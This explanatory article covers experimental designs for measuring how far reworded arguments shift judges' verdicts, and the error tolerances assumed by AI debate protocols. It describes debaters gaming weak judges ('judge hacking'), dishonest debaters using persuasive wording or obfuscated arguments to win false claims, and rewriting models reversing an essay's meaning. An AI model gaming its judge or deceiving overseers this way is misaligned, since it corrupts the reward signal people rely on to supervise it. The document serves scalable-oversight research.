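# Measuring how much judges' verdicts move when arguments are reworded: experimental designs and their use in testing AI debate

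## What is being measured, and why do debate researchers want to know it?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, usually a human. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. During training the verdict serves as the reward, so behaviour that wins debates becomes more common.

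The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth is the best way to win, and a judge who follows a debate between two strong opponents can recognise a right answer they could never have found alone. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most debates. A model that predicts these verdicts accurately will also reproduce the human judges' mistakes.

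All this assumes that the verdict depends on what the debaters claim and how well they support it. If it also depends on how they phrase their arguments, training will reward phrasing. Rewording experiments test this directly by changing an argument's wording, keeping its meaning the same, and measuring how much the verdicts move.

### One argument and two edits

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out a flaw: "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time."

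Suppose an experimenter rewrites Alice's sentence as "You can't go to Bali, because your passport will come too late." Only three of the original ten words remain, but the edit is meaning-preserving because the claim and the reason for it are the same. If the experimenter instead replaces "won't" with "might not" in the original sentence, nine of the ten words remain, but the edit is meaning-changing because Alice's reason goes from a certainty to a risk.

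An ideal judge responds only to claims and their support, and so gives the "too late" version the same verdict as the original. The ideal judge may change the verdict for the "might not" version, and probably should, because a passport that might be late is a weaker reason to rule out Bali. But the verdict doesn't have to change, since Alice may have another objection to Bali that settles the matter.

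Meaning-preserving edits make the cleaner test because the experimenter knows in advance that the verdict should not move, even without knowing the correct answer. This is an advantage for debate because, as Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the method is meant for problems with no other source of truth, where nobody can check directly whether the judge got the answer right.

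*Jagged Judges* (2026) applies the same standard to language models acting as judges. It measures "mechanical consistency", which is whether a verdict stays the same after changes that carry no new information, such as adding a random string of 64 characters to the judge's instructions or reversing the order of the two opposing arguments.

Passing such a test shows that a judge's verdicts are stable under rewording, but debate also needs them to be accurate. Rewording would not affect the verdicts of a judge who ignored the debate and tossed a coin, but those verdicts would be useless.

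### Verdict probability and shift

Two people can read the same transcript and disagree, and one person can read it twice and decide differently, so a changed verdict is weak evidence that rewording an argument caused the change. The useful quantity is the verdict probability, the chance that a judge drawn from a stated pool decides for a given side on a given text. Theorists of debate describe judges similarly. For example, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers, because people are stochastic.

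The words "from a stated pool" matter because a different pool of judges might have different verdict probabilities on the same texts. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and had each of them judge one debate about a detective story. Their results describe similar people reading similar debates, and might not hold for trained judges.

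The shift is the verdict probability on the edited text minus the verdict probability on the original. If 60% of the pool would decide for Alice on her original sentence and 70% on the rewrite, the shift is +10 percentage points. Measured for Bob, the shift is −10 points. An experimenter therefore has to choose whose side the number refers to before averaging shifts.

The ten-point difference directly affects training. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Alice's original sentence gets an average reward of 0.60 and the rewrite gets 0.70, so reinforcement learning will favour the rewrite even though the argument is the same.

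How much a ten-point shift matters also depends on what a protocol does with the verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for weak judging. With 101 judges who decide independently, Alice wins the majority about 16% of the time if the verdict probability for her is 0.45, and about 84% of the time if it is 0.55, so voting turns a 10-point shift into one of nearly 70 points. A shift from 0.80 to 0.90 barely changes the result of the vote, because Alice almost always wins in both cases.

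### Average, typical and largest shift

An experiment measures how much each of many edits shifts the verdict, and there are at least three ways to summarize those shifts in a single number. Each summary measures something different, so a reader who confuses them can draw badly wrong conclusions.

Here are three invented edits of one argument, all meaning-preserving, with the verdict probabilities taken as known exactly.

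| Edit | Original | Edited | Shift (points) | Size of shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +10 | 10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | −10 | 10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The average signed shift is (10 − 10 + 0) / 3 = 0. The average size of a shift, ignoring direction, is (10 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 6.7 points, and the largest shift is 10 points. A report that gave only the signed average would show no effect from rewording, even though two of the three edits each moved one judge in ten.

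Write d₁, d₂, …, dₙ for the shifts of n edits. Then:

- average signed shift = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n
- typical size = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n
- largest shift = the greatest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

The absolute value of the average shift can't exceed the typical size of a shift, which can't exceed the largest shift. A large average therefore proves that verdicts move, but an average of zero proves very little, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

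The average is the right measure of whether a particular style of writing helps the side that uses it. Liu and colleagues tested four manipulative styles, including jargon and padding, and found that verdicts moved 8.6 points on average towards the side whose speeches used them. The average could show this effect because each style was expected to push verdicts in a known direction. Ordinary paraphrases have no expected direction, so some will help and others will hurt, and the average will tend towards zero however sensitive the judges are.

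A similar problem can arise when a study reports only accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had language models look for the step where a piece of recorded reasoning went wrong, then had another model paraphrase the reasoning at that step. One judge, GPT-4.1, was right on 174 of 285 records before the paraphrase and 178 after it. That gain of four could come from four corrections and no new mistakes, or from forty corrections and thirty-six new mistakes. The judge's answers would be much less stable in the second case, so the study counts the changes in each direction as well as the totals.

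Changes in different judges' verdicts can also cancel out. If an edit wins over ten judges in a hundred and loses another ten, the shift in verdict probability is zero, even though a fifth of the judges changed their minds. This hardly matters for the debaters' reward if each debate gets a judge at random from the pool. It matters much more when judges are selected, because the selected group may consist mostly of judges who respond to the edit in the same way.

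The typical size of the shift measures how much the choice among ordinary wordings adds to the uncertainty of a verdict. It is probably the most useful of the three for a researcher who is comparing two debate formats or reading a transcript that could easily have been worded differently.

Debate theory is mostly concerned with the largest shift, because debaters are trained to win and so don't choose their wordings at random. If one phrasing in a thousand moves the verdict by 30 points, it barely changes the average shift or the typical size of a shift, but a debater that plays many thousands of games may well find it and keep using it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent attempts to train models by debate, including one by Wells and colleagues in which a weaker language model was the judge. Accuracy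 on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, which is usually called judge hacking.

Irving and Askell saw the same problem in experiments on honesty. An experimenter who picked debaters at random might conclude that honest arguments win, and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Similarly, an experimenter who tests randomly picked edits might conclude that wording barely affects verdicts, when practised debaters could learn which wordings sway judges.

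The largest shift is the hardest of the three to measure. The 10 points in the table are the largest shift among three edits. A fourth might move the verdict by 25 points, and no finite set of edits can rule that out, so an experiment by itself gives only a lower bound. The size of the edit also matters, because a 10-point shift is more worrying after one new word than after a complete rewrite. The sensitivity constant, L, accounts for this because it is the most the verdict probability can shift per unit of edit size.

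When both debaters are free to choose their words, the advantages of good phrasing cancel only if it helps true answers as much as false ones. They may cancel when the debaters are evenly matched, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues the manipulative styles were available to both sides. But if false answers gain more from good phrasing, skilled debaters on both sides will still leave the judge worse off, and an average pooled over true and false sides will hide this.

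### Where the question comes from

The original debate proposal treated the judge's ability as an empirical question. Irving and Askell made that question the centre of their 2019 paper, in which they asked social scientists for help. They describe debate as an amplifier. Good arguments on both sides make a strong judge stronger, because the debaters can point out biases and supply missing steps, but with a weak judge the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases. Their intuition is that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, but they say they do not know which side of it people fall on.

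Irving and Askell's own informal trials gave some reason for caution. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript identified the honest side. Two informal debates are too few to generalize from, but Irving and Askell concluded from them that the structure of a debate matters a great deal, which suggests that verdicts can depend on things other than the truth.

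They proposed experiments with human debaters as well as human judges, because the language models of 2019 could not argue well enough. Two of the seven research questions they list involve wording: whether people reason better when a question is stated in terms of frequencies, and whether calm, factual debates are easier to judge than emotional ones. Both concern which wording helps people judge best. None of the seven concerns how far a verdict moves when the wording changes slightly.

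The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project's *Cognitive Science* agenda includes a set of problems on scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot judge unaided. The only item under the heading "New questions where we are not aware of prior work" is a request for experiments with human subjects on "the effects of small perturbations on scalable oversight protocols in practice". The stated reason is that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs, but researchers may be unable to prove that their algorithms are stable.

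The item does not mention rewording, which is only one kind of perturbation it could mean. It could equally mean a slightly different question, a wrong answer to a subsidiary question, or a change of judge. Rewording is convenient to study because the experimenter can hold the meaning fixed and attribute any remaining change in verdicts to the wording. The formal stability conditions in debate theory concern errors in answers and verdicts, so an experiment on wording is relevant to them only through the verdicts that rewording changes.

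*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument that someone might use to justify deploying an AI research agent inside an AI company. One of its four main claims is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest. If a debater can win by rephrasing its arguments, good performance is weaker evidence of honesty.

The item was still on the institute's list in May 2026, but applications for funding have closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. None of the three projects that the announcement describes in detail includes an experiment on human judges.

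The claim "not aware of prior work" seems to hold up so far for human judges and small, meaning-preserving edits. Research with people has mainly tested whether debate makes them more accurate. Carro and colleagues, for instance, analysed 507 human decisions to find out whether debate corrects mistaken prior beliefs. The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the institute's question, but their edits were not small and sometimes changed the meaning. The padded speeches contained an additional supporting reason, and some of the others contained deliberate fallacies. Liu and colleagues also tried every edited debate on six language models first, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Their 8.6-point average therefore covers only edits that had already swayed at least one model.

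## What tolerances do debate protocols assume?

To prove that a debate protocol works, theorists have to assume something about the errors in verdicts, or about how those errors spread when the protocol combines many verdicts into one answer. These assumptions determine the protocol's tolerance, the largest error in verdicts that its guarantee allows.

The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no. A stochastic oracle answers yes with a fixed probability for each question, and that probability is the theoretical counterpart of the verdict probability.

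### Doubly-efficient debate and the K-Lipschitz condition

The proofs in the original debate paper assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of human verdicts this protocol requires need not grow with the length of the argument.

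The example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes a plan to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice carries out the plan and Bob checks her work.

1. At each step that needs judgement, Alice states the probability that a human rater would answer yes.
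2. A random draw with that probability fixes the answer, and Alice continues from there. Both debaters contribute random numbers to the draw, so neither can steer it.
3. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate at that step.
4. The verifier, which is the part of the protocol that consults people, puts that single question to many raters. Alice loses if the share who answer yes differs from her probability by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
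5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step stands.

The check has to be strict because Alice could shade every probability slightly in her favour. Each change might be too small for the verifier to catch, but over a long plan the changes could add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the protocol to plans in which small changes cannot add up to much. Write M for the computation that the plan describes, O for the oracle, and O′ for any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

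|P(M outputs yes using O) − P(M outputs yes using O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of yes on any single question. If K is 2 and no verdict probability changes by more than 3 points, the probability of the final output changes by less than 6 points.

A computation that asks one rater one question and returns the answer has a K of 1 (strictly, anything above 1, because of the "less than" sign). A computation with 100 checks that must all pass has a K of 100. It is certain to pass if every check is, but if each check passes with probability 0.99, it passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Lowering each check's probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the computation's by about 63 points. For smaller changes, the ratio of the second drop to the first approaches 100.

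Majority votes fall in between, and their K depends on the initial verdict probability. With 101 raters, K is about 8 if they are evenly divided and about 2 if the verdict probability is 0.9.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the verifier collects 192d² log 100 ratings. The logarithm is natural, since the sampling bound in the proof uses powers of e. The table applies these formulas to the three computations.

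| Computation | K | d | Largest error that passes | Ratings for one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's answer, passed on | 1 | 150 | 1/600 (0.17 points) | 20 million |
| Majority of 101 evenly divided raters | 8.04 | 1,206 | 1/4,824 (0.02 points) | 1.3 billion |
| 100 checks that must all pass | 100 | 15,000 | 1/60,000 (0.002 points) | 200 billion |

In the caffeine example, suppose Alice states that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob disputes that figure. With K = 1, Alice wins only if the measured share is between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

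### Is 1/600 a realistic requirement?

The figure of 1/600 comes from choices that Brown-Cohen and colleagues made to keep a proof simple, and it does not measure how much verdicts move under rewording. If debate needed human verdicts to be stable to 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point, it would be unusable. Nobody will collect 20 million ratings to settle one step of a debate, and no experiment on wording could realistically show that verdicts are that stable.

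When the correct answer is no, the theorem covers computations that output yes with probability below 1/3, and it guarantees that Alice wins with probability at most 2/5. This leaves a margin of 1/15, or 10/150. In the proof, 1/150 of the margin covers undetected errors in verdict probabilities, and the remaining 9/150 covers bad luck in sampling. Setting d to 150K keeps the effect of the undetected errors under 1/150.

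A successful protocol only has to keep Alice's chance below 1/2 by some fixed margin, since repeating the debate and taking the majority result can widen any such margin. Errors could therefore take up almost all of the 1/6 gap between 1/3 and 1/2. A proof that used this gap could tolerate errors of up to about 1/(6K). For K = 1 this is almost 17 percentage points, a hundred times the published tolerance. The protocol would then need more repetitions and more careful sampling by the debaters.

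The number of ratings is also higher than necessary. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a sixth as many ratings (about 3.3 million when K is 1) are enough for the same confidence.

The authors also wrote a version of the proof, with different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The paper's advice is "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The project's readme, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, and Irving's (2023) announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, describe the theorem without stating those constants. The 1/600 figure is the one printed in the paper, so a reader who needs an exact tolerance would do better to take it from the Lean code.

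The readme also notes that the paper requires one K to hold for every input, whereas the Lean version defines K for a fixed input. In the Lean version, a question that is easy to decide stably can therefore have a small K even if other questions for the same plan do not.

More important for experiments on wording, the verifier compares Alice's prediction about a text with raters' verdicts on that same text. Suppose 75% of raters find a flaw in a study when Alice describes it one way, and 85% when she describes it another way. She passes the check with either description if she predicts the right percentage for the one the raters will read. The raters could therefore be extremely sensitive to wording without causing her to fail.

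### Prover-estimator debate and ρ-stability

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument in enough detail for people to check any part of it. In recursive debate, she instead splits a claim into subclaims, then splits one of those, and so on until a person can judge what remains. This takes much less work, but it is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split a false claim so that one of the subclaims must be wrong but neither debater can find out which.

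For example, suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into 20 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, so he knows one of the 20 subclaims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, which may be beyond any computer he has.

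Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express his uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if Bob's estimates for the next set of subclaims contradict his previous estimate in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

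In the prime number example, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 95% and say that exactly one is false. Alice cannot find the false one either, so she will probably pick a true subclaim. She can then show only that Bob's probability was 5 points too low, so her reward is small.

But Bob can give the same estimates when all 20 subclaims are true. He is then only 5 percentage points off on each subclaim but completely wrong about the main claim, which he gives no chance of being true. An honest Alice gets as little reward for catching him as a dishonest Alice would. To rule out such cases, the protocol requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. The argument with 20 essential subclaims has ρ = 20, because if each subclaim's answer is wrong 5% of the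 time and no two are wrong at once, the main answer changes every time.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. If 200 of the 300 studies in a review find that a drug works, the majority disappears only when at least 50 of those 200 are wrong. If an adversary picks 50 of them at random to be wrong, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the majority disappears with probability 1. Since 1 = 4 × 1/4, this argument has ρ = 4. A narrower majority is less stable. If only 51% of the studies are favourable, the same calculation gives ρ = 51.

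The July 2026 revision changed the definition of ρ-stability. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is wrong given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, so it limits how often each subclaim is wrong but allows the errors to coincide in any pattern.

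Errors that occur together can make a verdict wrong far more often than independent errors. For example, a claim might be decided by the majority of three true subclaims, each judged wrongly 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.26% of cases. If errors always come in pairs, the majority is wrong in 4.5% of cases, about 17 times as often. A debater who finds a persuasive style can use it in every subclaim, so errors caused by wording will probably occur together, and a condition that covered only independent errors would miss them.

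Stability applies at every level of the argument, so the possible error is multiplied by ρ at each one. With ρ = 4:

- an error of at most 3% on the lowest subclaims becomes at most 12% one level up;
- the 12% becomes at most 48% at the next level;
- one level higher the limit would be 192%, which is no limit at all.

The error on the lowest subclaims would have to be below 0.1/64, or about 0.16%, to keep the error on the main claim below 10% after three levels. This assumes the worst case, but debaters have a reason to look for it.

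The theorem expresses the same problem as a shrinking reward. If an argument is ρ-stable and Alice can answer all its subclaims correctly, she earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest. Here d is the depth of the argument, meaning the number of times it is split, and is unrelated to the 150K in the other protocol. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256. If Alice answers only 90% of questions correctly, she can earn at most 0.9/256 on average, plus an allowance that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Training has to detect this small difference. The authors estimate that a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, which is 64 here. It would take about a thousand if each claim had ten subclaims and Bob picked one at random to challenge.

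The theorem assumes that the human answer to each question is correct and fixed, and the prover's reward in the last round, where rewards are largest, depends on that answer. In the proof, an honest Alice always states a direction for Bob's error, even when his estimate is exactly right. If Bob is also honest and the human answer is wrong 1% of the time, Alice loses 1/100 on average, which is more than the 1/256 that the theorem guarantees her. A more cautious Alice could avoid some of this loss by declining to name a direction, but the theorem by itself provides no tolerance for wrong human answers, even when ρ is small.

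The protocol relies on stability to let honest provers win, but not to reject false claims. Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice's average reward down when her argument is unstable. However, he can also defeat a true claim if every argument for it that Alice can find is unstable. This is an obvious risk for mathematical proofs, where one false step invalidates the whole proof. The authors suggest that debaters could give such steps as machine-checked proofs and reserve debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

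This explains why the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on stability but leaves the space for evidence of it blank. They argue that training will at best reproduce a slightly perturbed version of an ideal debate in which judges consider every branch, so they need to claim that small changes in input probabilities do not change the outcome. They do not yet know how to support that claim. They add that instability makes prover-estimator debate less useful but not unsafe, since the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question.

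The same safety case includes a separate claim about the accuracy of human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they require only a limit on systematic errors. They list how low that limit must be as an unsolved problem. An effect of wording counts as a systematic error if debaters can exploit it, because training then reinforces it.

### An assumption about the judges themselves

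At the end of the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could still work if the oracle answered a limited set of questions wrongly. Irving took up this problem in 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He proposed assuming that human judges are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions, without assuming anything about which questions those are.

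His protocol lets Bob overrule the judge. Bob picks at most an ε-fraction of the questions and can replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement. Her argument's success then cannot depend on human errors on an ε-fraction of questions, because Bob could have overruled those answers.

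Suppose the questions are whether each of the 300 drug studies is sound, and all count equally. If 200 are sound, Bob must overrule 50 of those answers to remove the majority, so the argument holds for any ε below 1/6. With ε = 1%, he can overrule only three. An argument with 300 steps that must all be correct fails if Bob can overrule even one, so it requires ε below 1/300.

The example favors Alice because it counts only questions that bear on her claim. A commenter on the post pointed out that these could be a tiny fraction of all the questions on which errors are counted, in which case Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice would have no chance. The result depends heavily on the distribution of questions used to measure ε.

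The same commenter asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's answers against. A reply suggested that researchers could estimate ε by comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time, or could raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly. The second approach gives as much protection as possible while keeping debate useful, but that may not be enough.

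Applying the assumption to people whose answers vary randomly also requires a definition of "wrong". One option is to count a question as wrong if the verdict probability for the correct answer is below 1/2. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 then makes the question count as wrong, but a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 has no effect on ε. To measure how much rewording adds to ε, an experimenter would need to know how many verdict probabilities are close to 1/2, as well as how far they move.

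### From a judge's sensitivity to the final answer

Only the ε-fraction assumption concerns the judges. K describes a computation that uses verdicts, and ρ describes how an argument divides into subclaims. Given the plan or argument and the probabilities or answers at which to evaluate it, a researcher could in principle calculate both without testing any judges. Neither number measures how people respond to wording.

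That information is in the judges' sensitivity constant L, which is the largest shift in their verdicts per unit of edit size. A short calculation combines L with K.

Let O be the oracle for the original texts, and let O′ be the oracle for the same texts after every one is reworded in some fixed way, with no edit larger than s.

1. By the definition of L, no verdict probability differs between O and O′ by more than Ls.
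2. By the K-Lipschitz condition, the final output probability changes by less than K times the largest such difference.
3. The final output probability therefore changes by less than KLs.

For example, suppose the size of an edit, s, is the share of words it changes, and L is 0.2. Then even changing every word shifts a verdict probability by at most 20 percentage points, and changing a tenth of the words (s = 0.1) shifts it by at most 2 points. If the computation has K = 8, its output moves by less than 8 × 2 = 16 points, so an output that was correct with probability 2/3 is still correct more than half the time. If the edits change a fifth of the words, the limit rises to 32 points, and the calculation no longer guarantees that the output is correct more than half the time.

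The same judges would pose little risk in a computation with K = 1, where the larger edit moves the output by less than 4 points. A protocol designer can therefore make up for sensitive judges with a more robust computation, or for a less robust computation with less sensitive judges. To tell whether judges are good enough for debate, the designer needs to know K and s as well as L.

The bound will often be pessimistic because it allows for every verdict to move by the full amount in the most damaging direction. However, if an experiment underestimates L, the calculated limit will be too low.

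Stability similarly limits the error in recursive arguments. If verdicts on the original texts are wrong with probability at most ε, verdicts on the edited texts are wrong with probability at most ε + Ls. After h levels, the error on the main claim is at most ρ^h(ε + Ls). With ρ = 4, two levels and the 2-point shift from the example, rewording can increase the error by as much as 32 points.

### When a debater writes the text

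In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the plan, which limits what Alice can do with wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a version in which the researcher only asks the question, and Alice has to propose a plan, justify each step, and carry it out. The plan and its justification are a witness, the term in complexity theory for a proposed proof that others can check. The protocol then runs as before, except that raters may now have to judge text that Alice wrote to persuade them.

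If the claim is true, the checking computation must accept at least one witness with probability above 2/3, so an honest debater needs only one good wording. If the claim is false, the computation must accept *every* possible witness with probability below 1/3, because a dishonest debater can try all the wordings.

Suppose the computation accepts a plainly worded false argument with probability 0.20. The acceptance probability must stay below 0.33 for every rewording, which leaves a margin of a little over 13 points. With K = 1, the condition holds if no rewording shifts any verdict probability by more than 13 points. With K = 8, the limit is about 1.7 points per verdict. Alice can rewrite the argument completely, so s is as large as it can be, and one sufficiently persuasive version would break the condition.

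The verifier's strict check doesn't protect against persuasive wording. If Alice words a false step so well that 90% of raters accept it, she can state a probability of 0.9, and the raters' verdicts will match it to within any tolerance. The check tests whether Alice predicted the raters' verdicts, not whether those verdicts are correct. Bob can't explain the trick to the raters either, because the protocol lets him stop the debate at a step but not argue against it.

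Prover-estimator debate has the same problem in its last round, where people judge part of Alice's proof. She writes each piece without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot adapt the proof to the challenge. This forces her to be consistent, but she can still word every piece as persuasively as she can.

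## How are edited versions of an argument made and checked?

The limit KLs holds only if L comes from edits that keep the meaning and have a known size. If an edit changes the argument itself, the experimenter may mistake the judge's good judgement for sensitivity to wording. Language models can easily write thousands of edits, so the main difficulty is checking them.

### Making a paraphrase set

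1. **Choose the arguments.** Include arguments for true and false answers, and some on which judges split evenly, because a verdict probability near 1 has little room to rise. (How many arguments to use depends on the design of the experiment.)
2. **List what must stay the same.** For each argument, write down the claims, the reasons for them, and how certain the debater is.
3. **Prompt a language model for rewrites of several sizes.** One prompt might ask for two or three new words, another for new wording in half the sentences, and a third for a complete rewrite. Ask for several versions of each.
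4. **Screen the rewrites for changed meaning.**
5. **Measure the size of each edit.** Models often miss the size in the prompt, so the analysis should use the measured size.
6. **Freeze the set.** Record every text, its size, and the reason for each rejection before any judge sees an edit.

The instructions to the rewriting model can be very specific. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested whether language models attend to a person or animal at little risk before an object about to be damaged. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of 285 questions once. Gemini had to keep the setting, the numbers, the exposure time and the order of the two possible actions, and it could not add hazards, moral rules or a third option. In one question, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on a watercolour. The rewrite mentions the watercolour before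 the spaniel but offers the same two actions in the same order.

Debate transcripts need an extra check because debaters quote each other. If Bob quotes Alice and the experimenter then rewords the passage he quoted, Bob appears to misquote her. The experimenter has to change the quotation as well, or choose arguments that nobody quotes.

Fixing the set of edited arguments before collecting verdicts prevents the verdicts from influencing which edits are kept. Liu and colleagues instead kept only debates that had already swayed a language model, which probably raised the average shift they measured. Li and colleagues did not use the tested models' answers to select rewrites, and they did not repair rejected ones. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of reworded instructions for AI agents, three annotators finished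 checking the rewrites before the researchers tested any agent, so they could not have known which rewrites would cause problems for the agents.

### Three measures of edit size

Suppose Bob argues, "Your passport will arrive before the flight to Bali leaves." One edit inserts "not" after "will". Another rewords the sentence as "You will have your passport by the time your Bali flight departs."

The simplest measure of how far an edited argument differs from the original is the share of words changed. This is the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A second measure compares the texts' embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. The third measure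 is a human rating of how much the meaning differs.

The word shares in this table are exact. The other values are invented, but a sentence and its negation often do have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

| Measure | "Not" inserted | Complete rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | 1/11, or 9% | 10/12, or 83% |
| Embedding distance | 0.08 | 0.10 |
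| Human-rated difference in meaning (0 to 100) | 95 | 5 |

The rewording changes nine times as large a share of the words as the edit that reverses Bob's claim. Their embedding distances are nearly the same, and only the human rating shows which edit changes the argument.

Embeddings can also make rewrites look closer in meaning than people think they are. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average embedding similarity of 0.93 between reworded instructions to language-model judges, well above the 0.80 that researchers commonly treat as high. People rated the same pairs 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the rating suggests that people saw differences between instructions that would easily pass a 0.80 cut-off.

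Human ratings are therefore the best of the three measures for screening edits, but they work poorly as s, because L divides by s and the edits that pass the screen all have ratings close to zero. If the rewording shifts the verdict by 5 points, using word share as s gives a ratio of 0.05/0.83, or 0.06. Using a human rating of 5 out of 100 gives 0.05/0.05, or 1, and a rating of zero makes the ratio infinite. An experimenter can avoid this by using human ratings to decide which edits preserve meaning and word share to measure their size.

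The measure of edit size, s, has to register every kind of edit in the set, because an edit of size zero that moves a verdict makes L infinite. Some measures based on counting words do not meet this requirement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and keeps only paraphrases that score below 0.8, in order to remove near-copies. The filter does this, but if s were 1 minus this overlap, any edit that only added words would have size zero, including the insertion of "not". Changes of layout have size zero on almost any count of words.

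A set of edits for estimating L needs small edits as well as complete rewrites, because L is a rate and the highest rate may come from a very small edit. One new word in a 50-word argument is an edit of size 0.02, so if it shifts the verdict by 5 points (0.05), the ratio is 2.5. Li and colleagues also rejected rewrites that did not change the wording substantially. That makes sense for a study of whether models' choices stay the same after rewording, but it would remove the small edits needed to estimate L.

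### How often do rewrites change the meaning?

A language model can change an argument's meaning even when its instructions are narrow. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*) had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model told to correct only grammar changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". These edits made the reason contradict the conclusion and made the conclusion more certain.

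The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led them to change its content. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the overall change with embeddings, so some of it could be stylistic. The grammar example still shows a real reversal, which a screen that only compared topics or counted words could easily miss.

Rewrites of shorter texts, made under stricter instructions, have done much better in human checks. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that a language-model judge applies. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) reworded the answers and essays that such judges grade. The table compares their checks with those of the studies above.

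| Study | Text reworded | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Questions about physical risks | Two language models had to accept each rewrite on four criteria; the authors inspected 50 | 262 of 285 accepted; no changed meaning found in the 50 |
| Weng and colleagues | Safety policies | Three people had to agree that six aspects of meaning were the same | 97% accepted at the first attempt |
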